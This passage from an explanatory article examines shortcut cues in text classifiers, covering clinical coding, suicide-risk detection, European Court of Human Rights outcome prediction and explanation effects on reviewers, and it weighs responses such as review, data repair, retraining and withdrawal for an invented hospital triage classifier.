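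Because of this repetition, a hospital that edits one mention of a suspected cue and leaves three will probably get the same code, and the cue will look harmless in the confirmation test. The reference evidence also varies between teams of coders. A second team tried to mark all the evidence for each code. Both teams gave 331 of the same codes to the same documents, but the second team's evidence included all of the first team's for only 55 of them.

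Other highlights are harder to judge. The models sometimes used a drug as evidence for a disease, such as "acyclovir" for shingles, or used a related illness, such as "anxiety" for depression. Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count, since doctors can prescribe the same drug for several conditions. A drug prescribed after the diagnosis also adds no independent evidence, much like the triage header.

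A hospital can test how much the drug's name affects the model's choice of code with two edits. The first keeps "shingles" and swaps "acyclovir" for an unrelated drug. The second keeps "acyclovir" and changes every mention of shingles to another infection that the drug treats. If the model still assigns the code for shingles after the second edit, the drug's name is enough by itself to produce that code, and the bill for a patient with the other infection will be wrong.

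### Suicide risk: errors the second model never sees

Some systems send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, built one for online posts. A BERT classifier gives the final label to short posts when it is confident. Long posts and those with middling probabilities go to a second stage, where several language-model prompts or smaller classifiers vote with BERT.

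BERT made the final decision on 15,681 of 23,200 Reddit test posts. Of these, 5,619 were labeled "suicidal", and BERT found 98.6% of them, missing about 79. The second stage can't correct these errors because it never receives the posts. With the language models voting, the whole system found 98.71% of the 11,603 suicidal posts and missed about 150. More than half of the system's misses therefore came from posts that only BERT classified.

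A second collection contained 1,605 posts that hint at suicide without mentioning it. The version of the system with language models found 99.94% of them, against 88.47% for BERT alone. But Song and colleagues sent the whole collection to the second stage because every post in it was implicit, and that information wouldn't be available in advance in real use. The posts averaged 420 word fragments, so the length rule might have sent most of them there anyway, but any short post that BERT classified as safe with high confidence would have stopped at the first stage.

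The Reddit labels could create a shortcut. Posts from a suicide support forum counted as suicidal and posts from a forum for teenagers as not suicidal, so a classifier could do well by recognising the forum. It might learn to associate homework with "not suicidal", and then confidently pass a short, desperate post about school. The team could test this by replacing mentions of school with mentions of work in such posts while keeping every sign of distress. As with "can wait" notes, the team should also look for signs of danger in the posts that BERT passes.

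*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer registry programme in the United States whose software codes pathology reports automatically when its confidence is high enough. Specialists then check about 10% of those reports. If a specialist disagrees with the diagnosis, they correct it and highlight the words that support the correction.

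If such a sample is random, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of 20 reports misclassified because of a shortcut. But the specialists would see only about two of them and might well take them for unrelated errors. A team could use part of the sample for confident predictions with poor alignment, grouped by word, and keep the rest random to find what the check misses.

### Law: paragraph numbers at the European Court of Human Rights

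The fullest example of finding and correcting shortcuts comes from law. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained models to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a human rights violation. The dataset labelled about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases "no violation" although they were inadmissible, which means the court had rejected them on formal grounds without examining the complaint.

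Inadmissible cases have a different layout from the others. Nearly all begin with a stock sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, that information is in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out, so their paragraph numbers start higher. A model could therefore predict many outcomes from the word "represented" or from a small paragraph number.

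Santosh and colleagues found the suspicious words by training small decision trees on word counts, removing the most predictive words, and training new trees on what was left. A legal expert on the team sorted the removed words into spurious and legally relevant, which took far less time than marking evidence in thousands of cases. The researchers also listed two cues that aren't words, text length and the country the complaint was against.

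Two interventions confirmed the suspicion. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could flip the models' prediction. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered the original model's macro-F1, which averages performance over the two outcomes, from 81.2 to 51.2. Some of that drop could have come from the unfamiliar format alone, because the model had never seen texts without numbers. Renumbering the paragraphs as a matched control would have made the result stronger, since it keeps the familiar format.

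The integrated gradients attributions agreed with the simpler method. After the researchers retrained the model without paragraph numbers, many of its highest-scoring words were also predictive in the trees. The beginnings of sentences scored highly too, which Santosh and colleagues interpret as the model counting sentences to estimate length.

They then trained the model against the remaining cues. Extra components tried to guess the country, the length and the presence of spurious words from the model's internal representation of a case. The main model learned to predict the outcome while making those guesses fail:

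training loss = error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in guessing the cues

A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the cues. To measure alignment, the researchers counted how many paragraphs an expert had marked as relevant, took the same number of the model's highest-scoring paragraphs, and calculated the share that the expert had also marked.

| Model, violation or no violation | Paragraphs matching the expert's | Macro-F1 |
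|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.2% | |
| Original | 29.7% | 81.2 |
| Retrained without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 82.7 |
| Also trained against country, length and words | 34.5% | 81.5 |

The original model predicted well but was barely better than chance at choosing relevant paragraphs. A model retrained without the numbers performed no worse, even though removing them from the test cases had severely reduced the original model's performance. Other information in the text could evidently replace the numbers, but that information may include other shortcut cues.

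Across this task and three related ones, the full correction raised the match roughly 3.5 to 6 points above the original. The gain is uncertain because the expert marked few cases and the standard errors are around 3 points. The expert also rated highlights from 40 cases, and scored the corrected model higher than the one without paragraph numbers, both for showing enough evidence and for avoiding irrelevant words.

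The match stayed below 50% on every task, and Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model switched to relying on spurious cues they hadn't found. A better retest than the alignment score would be to insert "represented" into the corrected model's cases, with a control word for comparison, and check whether predictions still flip.

Court staff write the facts section during the case and don't finalise it until the court has decided, so the outcome may influence what they include. Removing words can't fully correct for this, so a model meant to forecast decisions needs documents written before the decision.

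### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Sending a flagged case to a person helps only if that person notices the classifier's mistake. The best evidence on this comes from images. In Kayser, Menzat and colleagues' *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They saw the advice alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both.

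When the advice was wrong, people's accuracy was 6.2 points lower with only the written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points lower than with both. They still preferred the written explanations and thought the system with heatmaps was less accurate, although all four versions gave equally accurate advice.

Three radiologists had also rated whether each explanation was factually correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. When the system's advice was wrong, poor explanations helped people notice the error, but sound ones misled them. People who saw a sound written explanation of wrong advice were about 10% more likely to agree with the system than people who saw no explanation.

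A reviewer would probably catch a wrong label on a flagged note, because a highlighted form title looks absurd as a reason for "immediate". The triage note in the running example is riskier because its label is right. In the X-ray study, poor explanations sometimes led people to reject correct advice. Similarly, a nurse who sees only the highlighted header might downgrade a man in shock. The hospital should therefore have the nurse label the note before seeing the classifier's answer and highlights. She can then use the highlights to judge what went wrong.

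Kayser and colleagues didn't test text classifiers, and highlighted words may affect people differently from a heatmap on an X-ray. A hospital could test this by mixing notes whose labels are known to be wrong into the nurses' queue.

### Choosing a response

Once a team has confirmed a shortcut, it has five main choices. It can combine them, for example by reviewing the affected notes while it trains a replacement classifier.

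| Choice | What the hospital does | What it retests |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Sends affected notes to a nurse, whatever their confidence | The nurses' accuracy, and a random sample of the notes that skip review |
| Abstention | Gives those notes no label | Accuracy and missed emergencies among the notes that still get a label |
| Data repair | Removes form titles from the training notes or assigns them at random | Whether a simple model can still predict the label from traces of the form |
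| Retraining | Trains a new classifier on the repaired notes | The cue and control edits, calibration, thresholds and a search for new cues |
| Withdrawal | Stops using the classifier | The process that replaces it |

Review and abstention both need a rule for finding the affected notes. Searching for the words "Rapid assessment form" is simple but misses notes without the header, and the classifier also uses a missing header as evidence that the patient can wait. A better rule is to run the classifier on each note with and without the header and select the notes whose label changes. If the classifier uses only the header, every note will be selected, and reviewing them all amounts to withdrawing the classifier. Abstention also requires someone to handle the notes left without a label. Otherwise the system may look more accurate while urgent patients wait for a decision.

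**Data repair** often takes more than a few counterexamples. In the hospital's 1,000 notes, the header appears on 190 immediate notes and 16 others. One note in five is immediate overall, so the hospital would need 760 non-immediate notes with the header, 744 more than it has, before the header stopped predicting whether a note is immediate. In the film reviews, a name that agreed with the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy. Removing the header from all the notes, or giving every note a random title, would be much easier.

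Removing the form can leave traces, as removal did in the fake-news collection. The hospital can train a simple model on what remains of the form, such as its layout and length, and see whether it predicts the label better than guessing. The hospital should also repair the test notes, because otherwise a model that still uses the old rule will keep scoring well on them.

Retraining produces a different classifier, so old flags and thresholds no longer apply. The hospital should repeat the header edits on the notes it used before and on new ones, and report results for each label. It should also train several copies, since one may do well by chance. Annotators may be more useful labelling new texts than marking evidence in old ones. Metzner and colleagues found that adding pathology reports improved accuracy more than adding the same number of rationales.

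A team can also watch for the cue during training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, added a label-specific token to about 80% of the training texts and measured its share of the attribution after each of five passes through the data. The share peaked around the third pass. On clean validation texts, the models' best accuracy was 85–91%, only 1 to 4 points below that of models trained without the token, so accuracy alone gave little warning. The attribution method, gradient times input, takes little compute but did poorly on BERT in the earlier tests with planted words. A team can therefore use it for monitoring, but the header edits should remain the main retest.

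Dhayalkar also proposes a stopping point, the first pass after which attributions stay stable. It came at the third pass in every setting, with or without the token. The rule makes this result almost automatic, because it requires two consecutive changes whose average is no larger than the median of all four. If the changes shrink steadily, the median equals the average of the second and third, and that pair begins at the third pass. Stable attributions don't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut, since it may still be relying on the same one.

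Some teams may be able to alter a model without retraining it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* traced the effect of the actors' names to a few attention heads and switched those off. This reduced the average fall in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. The "bad" actor now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than 1 point, but the "good" actor still lowered it on negative reviews by 11, so retesting only positive reviews would have missed most of the remaining effect.

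**Withdrawal** makes sense when a shortcut affects serious decisions and no rule can isolate the affected cases. For the invented header classifier, it would make sense once the hospital changes its form. Some patients may wait longer if nurses have to read every note, so the hospital should also measure delays and missed emergencies under the manual process. Before the classifier returns, it should pass the retests for retraining and then run for a while on live notes without influencing care.
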